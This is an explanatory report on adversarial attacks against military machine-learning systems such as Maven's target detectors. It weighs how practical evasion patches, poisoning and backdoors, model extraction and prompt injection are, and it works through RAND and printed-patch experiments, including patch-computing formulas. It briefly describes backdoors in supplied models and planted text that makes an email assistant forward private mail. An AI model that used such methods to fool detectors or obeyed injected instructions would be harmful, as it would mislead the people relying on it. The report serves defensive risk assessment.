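# Adversarial attacks on military machine learning and their priority among defence risks

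## How machine learning is used in defence and how it can be attacked

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer derives rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them. Armed forces use it to recognise targets, sort surveillance imagery, guide drones, classify radio signals and advise commanders. An adversarial attack deliberately manipulates such a system's inputs, training data or model to make it give wrong outputs. Much of the research on these attacks concerns civilian systems such as image classifiers and spam filters. A defence ministry has to judge how far the results apply to its own equipment and how much protection is worth buying.

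### Military uses

The Maven Smart System is probably the best-documented case. It is the US Department of Defense's main software for intelligence and targeting, and the data company Palantir integrates it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how target recognition looks to the user. Computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The user picks a box, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same display. US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Every US combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in each region) was already using it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration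 With Focus on Maven* (2026).

Militaries also use machine learning for an older problem, sorting imagery. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Software now searches the images first, and analysts check what it flags. This takes far fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had used more than 2,000. But hardly anyone now looks at the images the software doesn't flag.

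A decision-support system gathers and analyses information and suggests conclusions or actions to commanders. In Maven, one such system, an algorithm ranks the weapons that could carry out a strike. A large language model (the kind behind chatbots) answers questions in ordinary English and analyses documents that users upload.

Drone guidance uses the same image recognition to steer. A model picks out an object in the camera image, and the autopilot flies towards it. The trade outlet DefenseScoop reports that, during a US exercise called Operation Lethal Eagle, Northrop Grumman demonstrated a drone named Lumberjack that detected targets autonomously through Maven. A manufacturer's demonstration does not establish routine use in combat. Signal classification models use a short radio recording to identify the type of transmitter or the way it encodes its signal, which helps an operator distinguish,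 for example, an air-defence radar from a civilian one.

### Training, use and the two kinds of error

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the model labelled examples, such as photographs marked "truck" or "tank", and computes a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. The program then uses calculus to find the slope of L with respect to every weight, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. After many rounds, engineers test the model on examples they held back from training and usually freeze the weights. In the second stage, called inference or deployment, the model computes an output for each new, unlabelled input.

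An object detector is a model that locates and classifies objects in an image. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. The operator sets a threshold, and only boxes that score above it appear on the screen. A real launcher that scores below the threshold is a missed target, and a shed labelled as a launcher that scores above it is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold results in fewer missed targets but more false alarms.

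The balance between missed targets and false alarms matters because targets are rare. Suppose a day's flying yields 10,000 image tiles, of which ten show a missile launcher. If the detector finds 90 per cent of launchers and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the empty tiles, analysts see nine launchers and about 100 false alarms. An attacker could hide one of those nine launchers, or could raise the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent, which would give the analysts about 500 false alarms and may well lead them to stop trusting the tool.

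These errors harm a military user in different ways. The missed launcher survives and can fire, and nobody has a reason to search that tile again. Most false alarms only waste an analyst's time, but if one gets past the analyst, a unit can waste a munition, reveal its position by firing, or kill civilians. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020), by Shipp, Clouse and colleagues from the US Army, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense's AI centre, draws the same distinction for network defence, where a forced miss lets malicious software pass as harmless and forced false alarms stop the system from giving usable answers. The paper adds a third aim for attackers, to provoke a particular reaction from whatever relies on the model.

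Published scores can hide whether an attack made a detector miss real objects or report false ones. Researchers often report how far an attack lowers mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how well a detector locates and names objects, but both kinds of error lower that score. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, also lists the share of objects that vanish from the detector's output and the rise in false detections as separate measures. The first is more useful to a commander worried about hidden launchers.

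### Which attack strikes at which stage

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a standard taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (AI 100-2). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur, and then by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data a model learns from. The crudest version swaps labels, so that tanks are labelled as trucks. If this makes the model worse across the board, its accuracy falls in ordinary tests, and engineers can catch the problem before fielding. Targeted poisoning is much harder to notice because it causes errors on only a few chosen inputs and barely changes the overall score. Some versions need no false labels, because the attacker slightly alters the training images and leaves the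 labelling to the victim.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first published example, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled them as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. To use this method, an attacker must reach the training data and later put the trigger in front of the sensor. A supplier can also deliver a model that already contains a backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which the backdoor survived further training by the buyer. The Department of Defense does buy models from outside suppliers, including Anthropic, whose Claude has been the language model in Maven.

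Evasion attacks happen while a model is in use. The attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself.

Prompt injection also happens during use, and it affects language models. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a document can act as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues describe how planted text can make an email assistant forward private messages to the attacker. Any military assistant that summarises captured or intercepted documents would be vulnerable in the same way.

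Model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, involves querying a deployed model and training a copy on its outputs. The copy generally cannot be exact, but an approximate one can be enough because the attacker mainly wants to use it to develop other attacks. Breaking into a server and copying the model's weights would work at least as well. NIST treats attacks on the surrounding computer systems as ordinary cybersecurity, so the same risk may fall under two budgets in a defence ministry.

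### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest evasion attack to write down comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training holds the example fixed and asks how the loss changes with each weight. Their attack holds the weights fixed and asks how the loss changes with each input, for instance with the brightness of each pixel. It then moves every input one small step in the direction that raises the loss:

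x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input and x′ the altered one. The gradient ∇L lists the slopes of the loss, one for each value in x. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, and ε sets the step size, so no value changes by more than ε. The computation takes one backward pass through the network, the same routine that training uses.

A linear model shows why small changes to each input can be enough to fool a classifier. Suppose the model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports "vehicle" if the total is positive and "background" if it is negative. An image of a vehicle scores +0.5. To raise the loss on this image, the attacker must lower its score, so they subtract ε = 0.1 from each input with a positive weight and add 0.1 to each input with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score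 by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Together, the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0, from +0.5 to −0.5, and the model reports "background".

In general, the score shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs, which is very large for images. With 100 inputs instead of 1,000, the same step would have moved the score by only 0.1, which would not have changed the answer.

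Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If a separate coin toss decides whether each of the thousand inputs moves up or down by 0.1, the effects largely cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.03, a sixteenth of what the attacker needs. A detector can therefore perform well in trials with haze and sensor noise and still fail against a computed pattern.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6 per cent error had 99 per cent error at ε = 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is ink, although people can still read digits altered this much. A small neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent, so raising the confidence threshold would not screen out such errors. These results show that the weakness exists, but they do not indicate how often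 an attack would work on a fielded detector, because the networks were tiny by present standards and the images never passed through a camera.

Researchers are less sure why networks have this weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it arises because networks behave near any given image much like the linear model above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly. Many networks are made up of pieces within which the output is exactly linear, so it is possible to count the pieces between an original image and its altered version. There were many, and more in the attack's direction than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear between the two images. The attack method still works. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on features that do not match human perception. They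 also point out that the widely used learning algorithms lack security proofs of the kind cryptographers can offer for some ciphers. Buyers therefore have to depend on tests, which cover only the attacks that somebody thought to try.

### Knowledge and delivery

Calculating the gradient in the formula requires the model's weights. An attack made with full knowledge of the target model is called a white-box attack. Vassilev and colleagues call this a very strong assumption but justify it as a worst case for testing. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's inner workings and can at most send it inputs and read its outputs. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries to find an alteration that works. A commercial cloud service will answer that many, but Maven runs on classified networks, where an enemy cannot easily query it.

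The remaining option is transfer, in which an attack computed on one model also works against another. The attacker trains a substitute for the same task, computes a white-box attack on it and tries the result on the real target. Goodfellow and colleagues measured transfer between an ordinary small network and one they had trained to resist the attack. Altered digits computed on the resistant network caused 40.9 per cent error on the ordinary one, compared with 89.4 per cent for digits computed on the ordinary network itself. Digits computed on the ordinary network caused 19.6 per cent error on the resistant one. Both networks were of the same type and had learned from the same public set of digits, which favours transfer. An opponent who must guess at the training data and design of a secret military model should probably expect less success.

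How an attack is delivered matters as much as what the attacker knows. A digital attack alters the image file after the sensor has recorded it, so the attacker must already have access to the system, and someone with that access might do better to delete the image. In a physical attack, the attacker alters the scene by painting a vehicle or attaching a printed adversarial patch to it. The pattern has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and despite the limits of the printer and the camera. In one digital demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. A change that small would be unlikely to survive printing, so physical attackers tend to use bold, visible patterns, which they compute over many simulated views. Object detectors are also harder to fool than plain classifiers, because a detector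 examines many candidate boxes at different scales and the pattern has to work in all of them.

### The question of priority

Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning posted between 2021 and July 2024. That count reflects academic interest, and real attackers may prefer simpler methods. In a study that the NIST taxonomy summarises, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing the changes. Phishing is very different from war, and a state has more patience and money than a fraudster, but the finding suggests that an opponent will start with simple methods.

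Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave open how an organisation should decide about its AI systems given these attacks. Shipp and colleagues wrote in 2020 that showing an attack can work does not measure its real-world risk, and that in some domains a single catastrophic failure may matter more than a percentage. An organisation still has to decide within a fixed budget. An engineer who spends a year hardening a detector against computed patterns cannot spend that year countering decoys or jamming, or patching a vulnerable server. Whether the work is justified therefore depends on how likely an opponent is to try such a pattern and how much the opponent would gain.

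## What an attacker must know, reach and gain

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can afford. An assessor who writes one for a particular system can judge how likely an opponent is to attack that system, which nobody can do for machine learning in general. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a short version to the US Department of Defense. They work at RAND, a US research organisation. The assessor first sets out which mission the system supports and how well the model must perform for that mission, and then answers four questions:

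1. Does the opponent want to interfere with this mission or system?
2. What can the opponent plausibly do to influence the model's outputs?
3. What would that cost the opponent?
4. What could the defender do about it, and at what cost?

### A hidden asset and three sensors

Zhang and colleagues based their analysis on a vignette in which Blue, the US side, is looking for a high-value asset belonging to Red. Blue has optical cameras, synthetic aperture radar (radar that builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path) and signals intelligence, in this case intercepted speech. Models search each feed, a fusion program combines their detections, and analysts review only the positive ones.

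Red wants to keep Blue from finding the asset. It can use stealth, so that the models fail to detect the asset, or decoys, which overwhelm the analysts with false alarms. Successful stealth may go unnoticed for a long time, but analysts look at decoys, and Blue can retrain its model on the ones they recognise. RAND concluded that adversarial attacks pose less risk to the department than academic research implies, but it studied only stealth, so this conclusion does not cover decoys. The vignette also assumes that Red has a motive to attack. For a real system, an assessor would need intelligence on whether an adversary such as China or Russia plans to attack it.

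RAND assumes a physical attack, in which Red changes what Blue's sensors pick up. Red can paint or cover the asset, put reflectors or transmitters near it to confuse the radar, and distort its own radio messages as long as the recipient can still understand them. Red cannot choose the height or angle from which Blue looks. Each method works against only one kind of sensor; a printed pattern, for example, does not affect radar.

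The protection the three sensors give depends on the fusion rule. Suppose each sensor would normally find the asset, and each of Red's three tricks works half the time, independently of the others. If a single detection is enough to alert an analyst, the asset stays hidden only when all three tricks work, which happens one time in eight. If Blue waits for two sensors to agree, Red needs only two tricks to work, and the asset stays hidden half the time. Zhang and colleagues warn that a simple majority vote may fail. They cite a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after two of its three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, although nobody was attacking the car. Ordinary conditions can defeat several sensors at once, so assuming independence probably overstates Blue's protection.

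The attacker has to find out what the defender uses, collect and label images, train a substitute model and compute a pattern, then make the pattern and keep it in place. By comparison, a camouflage net requires no computing. In RAND's own trials, computed patches on a jeep stopped working once the observing drone climbed above about 100 feet, and plain static disrupted a speaker-recognition model more than a computed attack did.

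Blue can usually retrain its model against an attack it has discovered. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a fix takes days to weeks to develop and hours to install, and that training personnel takes weeks. They do not estimate how long Blue would take to notice the attack, which depends on luck, statistical alerts and the frequency of spot checks. In their reading of the radar contest of the Second World War, the advantage went to the side that was quicker to recognise that the enemy had defeated its equipment. Spot checks of images that the software did not flag may therefore be one of the better uses of Blue's resources.

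### What secrecy is worth

The resources Red needs depend partly on how much it must know about Blue's model, which Zhang and colleagues tested experimentally. As Blue's model, they trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels and showing an object from one of ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships. The classifier got 73 per cent of clean images right. Red then used the fast gradient sign method to alter 10,000 images that the model had never seen, and could change every pixel. In the white-box case, Red worked from Blue's own weights. In the other four cases, it had to train a substitute model, and the rules of the experiment made it guess wrong whenever it lacked a piece of information.

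| RAND's name for the case | Blue's training data | Blue's network design | Blue's weights | Points of accuracy lost | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | known | known | known | 65 | 8% |
| Incomplete full knowledge | known | known | unknown | 63 | 10% |
| Partial knowledge | known | unknown | unknown | 57 | 16% |
| Minimal knowledge | unknown | known | unknown | 58 | 15% |
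| Black-box attack | unknown | unknown | unknown | 55 | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would score 10 per cent, so even the black-box attack left Blue with a nearly useless model. Red's attack lowered accuracy by 65 points with full knowledge of the model and still by 55 with none. Once Red had the data and the design, adding the weights, which it would presumably have to steal, lowered accuracy by only 2 more points.

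Secrecy probably helped so little because Red could still train a similar model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 images are so alike that a substitute trained on Red's own collection came out close to Blue's model. When two models have learned similar rules, a change to an image that raises the loss on one tends to raise it on the other. Red's guess about the design was also close, with the same kind of network but 32 hidden layers instead of 64. (A note in the report describes Blue's network as having three layers, so these numbers may refer to the width of a layer.) The researchers then blurred Red's training images heavily to imitate a different sensor and repeated the black-box attack. Blue's accuracy rose only from 18 to 20 per cent.

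A military detector differs from this classifier because it has to find small objects in large scenes, its training images are not public, and Red has to deliver the change through a real sensor. But Red owns the asset and can photograph it from every side, so Red may have better pictures of it than Blue does. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites tests under more realistic conditions in which attacks with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for white-box attacks. The two studies measured different things, but secrecy clearly helped the defender far more in the second. RAND advises the department to repeat its experiment on models in actual use. Until someone does, neither figure is a safe basis for planning.

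Blue can also try to make stolen knowledge useless. RAND tested "shelved" models, where Blue splits its training data, trains a separate model on each part and swaps in a fresh one if the enemy steals the one in use. With three models, each trained on a third of the data, accuracy under the black-box attack was only 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels in a secret way before classification protected much better against the attacks, but it lowered Blue's own accuracy by 20 per cent. Zhang and colleagues still advise the department to protect weights and training data first, although they concede that leaked details gave Red only a minor advantage in this experiment.

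### An intruder inside the network

The experiment let Red edit image files directly, which in war would require access to Blue's network. Zhang and colleagues exclude this route from their assessment because it begins with a cyberattack, and an intruder with that access could also launch more destructive attacks.

However, an intruder who could destroy Blue's systems may prefer to alter their output. If Red wipes Blue's image server, Blue will soon know and will look for the asset another way. But Blue may go on trusting its detector for months if Red only makes one launcher disappear from the output. RAND's researchers themselves note that an intruder could manipulate data subtly and keep its foothold.

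A better argument against altered pixels is that an intruder can stay unnoticed without them. Drawing on their work at the US Sandia National Laboratories, Smith and Ingram (2025) argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that, for someone with network access, cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. Such an intruder can change the model's weights, slow the system down or flood it with false alarms. To hide a launcher, the intruder could delete the detection before it reaches the analyst's screen, or raise the confidence threshold for launchers. Raff and colleagues give the medical example of someone who could falsify a cancer diagnosis by editing the patient's record instead of the scan.

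Altering pixels still has some advantages for an attacker. If a detector misses a launcher in a normal-looking picture, it seems to have made an ordinary mistake, whereas an edited threshold is evidence of tampering if anyone finds it. An intruder might also control a camera or a data link but be unable to reach the computer that runs the model. The intruder would still need a good copy of the model, and would have to alter every frame that shows the launcher without delaying the feed. Pixel attacks therefore seem practical in few situations. Changing the model's weights or deleting its detections is much more plausible, and a ministry would mostly counter those attacks with ordinary network security.

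An intruder could also copy the weights, leave, and use them to design a pattern for the real vehicle. For this reason, Raff and colleagues treat a hardened model as a second line of defence, useful mainly after a breach. They make an exception for models that the attacker can study at leisure. The antivirus company Cylance, for example, sold a detector that ran on customers' computers. Outsiders worked out which pieces of text it associated with safe files and added them to malicious ones, which the detector then passed as harmless. A drone that carries its model on board creates the same problem if it comes down in enemy territory.

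### What real attackers do

If computed attacks were attractive to attackers, somebody would probably have been caught using one by now. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. Most of the web pages that confused the phishing detector in their other case study were unlike anything in its training data. Even so, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

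Apruzzese and colleagues also show that academic researchers are poor at measuring the resources an attack takes, which matters for RAND's third question. Researchers usually count the queries an attack sends to the target. In a 2021 contest to slip web pages past a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing and computed nothing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour. An assessor estimating how many engineers Red would need, and for how long, will find little published help.

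Surveys of practitioners also suggest that such attacks are uncommon. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. About 17 per cent had seen someone or something circumvent one of their AI systems, but only five people described an adversarial attack. Three reported evasion and two reported poisoning. Two of the evasion reports concerned errors by self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In one poisoning case, employees of a partner company who labelled the training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

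In a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. Only 4.1 per cent gave outsiders access to the model and a way to submit inputs, both of which a white-box evasion attack requires. When access to the model was not required, the share rose to 34.6 per cent. In a further 7.4 per cent of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but saw nothing in return. A reconnaissance camera fits this last case, because people on the ground can put objects in front of it but never see the detector's score. Red might learn something from which vehicles Blue strikes, but it would lose a vehicle each time.

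This lack of feedback matters because an attacker can use feedback instead of gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. Red could not use this method because it would not get an answer from the model after each attempt.

The record of attacks on civilian systems is a limited guide to war, because criminals attack every day, whereas a state might keep a working method secret until the first week of a conflict. Armed forces also rarely publish their failures, and a successful evasion attack may leave no trace other than an undetected target.

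### When hardening pays

RAND's fourth question concerns the defender's costs, and Raff and colleagues offer a formula for one of them, the accuracy that a hardened model usually gives up. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that hardening loses, and p the share of inputs that an attacker has manipulated. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attacker costs cₐ. Assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, and that the hardened model errs no more often on manipulated inputs than on others. Leaving aside the expense of training, hardening pays if

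cₐ · p · (A − z) > cₙ · (1 − p) · z

The left side is the harm that hardening prevents, and the right side is the harm from the additional ordinary errors it introduces. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition reduces to z < p·A. For a model with 95 per cent accuracy and attacks on 1 per cent of inputs, hardening must reduce accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points to be worthwhile. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not harden their models.

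In a military setting, attacks may be much rarer and each success much more harmful. Suppose Red manipulates one image tile in 10,000. If all errors do equal harm, hardening justifies an accuracy loss of less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If overlooking the launcher does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, hardening justifies a loss of up to about 8.6 points. That figure assumes every attack works. If only a third do, as in the more favourable results on secrecy, and the model keeps its usual 5 per cent error rate on the rest, the limit falls to about 2.9 points.

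## Hiding vehicles from cameras

The case for hardening a model depends on how often attacks on it succeed. Researchers have tried to measure this for overhead cameras by testing adversarial patches in simulation and on real vehicles. Their results range from almost complete success in simulation to no effect on a drone's camera a few dozen metres up.

### How to compute a patch

To hide a vehicle, an attacker has to push every box around it below the operator's threshold. Many detectors give each candidate box an objectness score, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely the box is to contain an object. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector of this kind, which they had retrained to find cars from above. They looked for the patch P that minimises

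L(P) = s + 0.01 · N(P) + 2.5 · T(P)

Here s is the highest objectness score in the image. N measures how far the patch's colours are from those a printer can produce. For each pixel of the patch, the program finds the nearest colour on a list of printable ones and adds the distance between the two colours to N, so a bright red that would print as a dull red increases the penalty. T adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping T low makes the pattern smoother, which helps because printers and cameras tend to lose fine speckle.

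The program starts with a patch of random colours. It pastes the patch onto the cars in a set of training photographs, varies its size slightly, rotates it by up to 20 degrees either way, changes its brightness and contrast, and adds noise. It then runs the detector and calculates how each pixel of the patch affects L. It adjusts the patch slightly to lower L, then repeats the process with new random changes. Like the fast gradient sign method, this is a white-box attack, but the patch is meant to work on average over many views.

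A patch designed to work across many views is much weaker in any single one. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this effect on 24 simulated aerial images. They attacked a segmentation model, which labels each pixel as vehicle, road and so on instead of drawing boxes. Patches computed separately for each image hid the vehicle in all 24, even with printable colours, while a single patch computed for all vehicles, heights and placements hid it in 10. A patch that hides a vehicle in one image may therefore fail in the next frame.

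### From the computer to the car roof

Planes and ships are too large to hide easily under camouflage nets. In an early military study, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Den Hollander, Adhikari and colleagues (2020) at the Dutch research organisation TNO digitally added patches to large military assets in drone imagery. They found that a patch could hide a whole object while covering only a small part of it, and they called patches a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. But nobody had yet photographed a printed patch from the air.

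Du and colleagues did so a year later. They printed roof patches of 119 by 84 centimetres and strips 3.2 metres long to lay on the ground around a car. They filmed a street from a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. On the street, the roof patches reduced two cars' average objectness scores to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal, and still worked when the cars were moving. In the car park, the scores of three cars fell to 21, 51 and 75 per cent of normal.

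Whether such a reduction hides a car depends on the detection threshold. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a fall to 21 per cent of the normal score leaves it at 0.19, and the detector misses the car. If the score falls only to 75 per cent, it is still about 0.68, and the operator sees a box around the car in most frames. The attackers also had the unusual advantages of knowing the detector's weights and having computed each patch from hundreds of photographs of the same street or car park, taken from the same height.

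It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the computed pattern, because any large sheet of paper on a roof changes how the car looks. In the digital part of their study, Du and colleagues tested random patterns of the same size, which lowered scores in the car park by 51 per cent on average. On real cars in the same car park, the computed patches lowered two of the three scores by 49 and 25 per cent. The digital and physical measurements aren't strictly comparable, and the researchers did not print a random pattern to test on the real cars.

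Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital experiment with the same type of detector and also give results in mean average precision. The detector scored 56 per cent on clean images, 20 per cent with a random pattern on the roofs and 6 per cent with a computed patch. The random pattern alone caused more than two thirds of the drop. Woo and Lee also varied the weight on smoothness, which Du and colleagues had set at 2.5. For strips around the car, the computed pattern reduced objectness by 33 per cent with no smoothing, 81 per cent with a weight of 1 and 47 per cent with a weight of 40, which made the pattern almost a single colour.

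In both digital studies, strips on the ground lowered objectness more than roof patches did, but they worked less well on the real street. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips only work if they are in exactly the right place relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. In both studies, training a patch on simulated rain, fog and snow also made it less effective at lowering objectness. But in Woo and Lee's figures, these patches reduced mean average precision slightly more than patches trained without simulated weather, so the finding depends on the measure.

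Woo and Lee's paper adds no new physical evidence. Its physical results are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whom the table credits as the source. Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless cite it as one of two independent studies that found patches less effective in the physical world than on a computer. Gavin Hartnett, the lead author of the other study, also co-wrote the RAND report. Counting papers therefore overstates how many people have tried patches on full-size vehicles.

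### What a printer can reproduce

Earlier researchers penalised unprintable colours using a generic list, whereas Shrestha and colleagues measured the colours an actual printer produced. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were on average 46 per cent less saturated than the originals. They then computed two kinds of patch with otherwise identical settings, one using only the measured colours and the other using an evenly spaced set that the printer could only partly reproduce. They computed each kind three times from different random starts and tested the patches on 11 models in a simulated city.

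The measured colours, though more restricted, did not always produce a weaker attack. They did better than the idealised colours in every run on three of six segmentation models. The largest difference was on DeepLabv3, which missed the vehicle in 78 per cent of images with the measured colours and 66 per cent with the idealised ones. The idealised colours did better on two of the four object detectors.

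Tests of eleven more patches showed that neither the number of inks nor their saturation explained the difference, although very dull colours weakened the attack. Three random palettes with the same number of inks and about the same lightness and saturation had success rates of 3.5, 11.3 and 13.6 per cent. The particular hues seem to matter, but the researchers don't know why. Defenders therefore can't rely on the limits of printing alone for protection.

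For a patch 1.2 metres wide, about the size of the one Du and colleagues put on roofs, the practical limits together cut success against one segmentation model from 4.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. These limits required the patch to use printable colours, avoid fine detail and resemble an ordinary printed design. A two-metre patch under the same restrictions reached 12.7 per cent. A plain grey square of that size, which needs no computing, came fairly close at 8.2 per cent.

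Even the two-metre patches had very little effect on object detectors, the kind of model that draws boxes in Maven. Shrestha and colleagues compared each computed patch with an ordinary printed design of the same size. The ordinary design made the four detectors miss between 1.1 and 4.9 per cent of the vehicles they had previously found. In the main comparison, the computed patches raised that share by at most 2.6 percentage points, even on the detector whose weights the attackers had used.

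The researchers then printed the patch at model scale, stuck it on two die-cast vehicles and photographed them with and without it. A small model close to the camera fills as many pixels as a real vehicle further away, so they could reproduce the view from a chosen height. In 21 pairs of photographs that matched heights in the simulation, the detector found the vehicle every time. Shrestha and colleagues calculate that the patch's true success rate could be as high as 13.3 per cent. If it were 12.1 per cent, the rate they give from simulation, the patch would fail 21 times in a row about 7 per cent of the time. The pairs also came from only seven camera positions, which further weakens the evidence. Tests on a scale model also can't show how haze, sunlight and a moving aircraft would affect the result.

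### The jeep flights

RAND's drone flights were the more demanding test on a full-size vehicle. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They attached patches to the jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. To test the attacker's best case, they computed the patches with full knowledge of three detection models, used printable colours and designed one patch to work at different scales.

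On a computer, the patches reduced detection to nearly zero for all three models. In the real footage, they disrupted the models only when the drone flew no higher than about 100 feet. Even at 100 feet, the patches did not hide the jeep in the examples RAND published, though two of the models split it into two objects. A score that requires an accurate box would count this as a failure, but an analyst would see two boxes on one jeep.

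None of the models in RAND's trial had a class for jeeps, two were not designed for desert, and one often labelled the jeep as a building even without a patch, so RAND counted whether a model located the jeep at all. A model that already struggles with a vehicle should be easier to confuse, which makes the patches' failure more convincing. However, Du and colleagues lowered scores from 60 metres (about 200 feet) with patches fitted to that exact place and height. RAND's 100-foot figure comes from one set of patches, models and cameras, so planners should not use it as a general safe height.

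### Pixels on the patch

The height matters because it changes how many pixels the patch fills. If each pixel covers 2 centimetres of ground, a patch one metre wide spans 50 pixels, and the camera records most of its pattern. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres, the patch spans about three. Each pixel then averages the colours over a 30-centimetre square, so a red and green pattern becomes a brownish smear. A vehicle four metres long still spans about 13 pixels and keeps its outline and shadow, so a detector trained on such images may still find it at distances where the patch no longer works.

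Shrestha and colleagues' simulation shows how quickly this happens. The table covers views from almost directly overhead, with a two-metre patch tested on the segmentation model they had computed it for. The pixel counts follow from the simulated camera's focal length.

| Height of camera | Pixels across the patch | Vehicles lost by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | about 75 to 47 | 69% |
| 30–40 m | about 47 to 36 | 18% |
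| 40–50 m | about 36 to 28 | 7% |
| 50–63 m | about 28 to 23 | 4% |

Each row is based on only 55 to 68 images of three vehicles, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the fall is steep. The patch lost most of its effect while it was still more than 30 pixels wide.

An attacker can respond with a coarser pattern, because larger areas of colour mix less when the image shrinks. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025), which the US Air Force's research office supported, describes a program that groups neighbouring pixels into larger areas of one colour and adjusts their boundaries and colours as it computes the patch. The paper reports that the method improved attacks both on a computer and in physical tests, but the physical tests used a screen and life-sized cardboard people, and the target was a person detector.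 The method is unlikely to help a patch that spans three pixels, since that leaves almost no room for a pattern.

The attacker's other option is a larger patch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Red might need patches at least the size of football fields, which would suit only stationary targets. By a rough calculation, a patch must be 15 metres wide to span 50 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel, which is far too big for a jeep but much smaller than a football field. A patch would need to be 100 metres wide only if each pixel covered two metres, and at that resolution a jeep would be about two pixels long.

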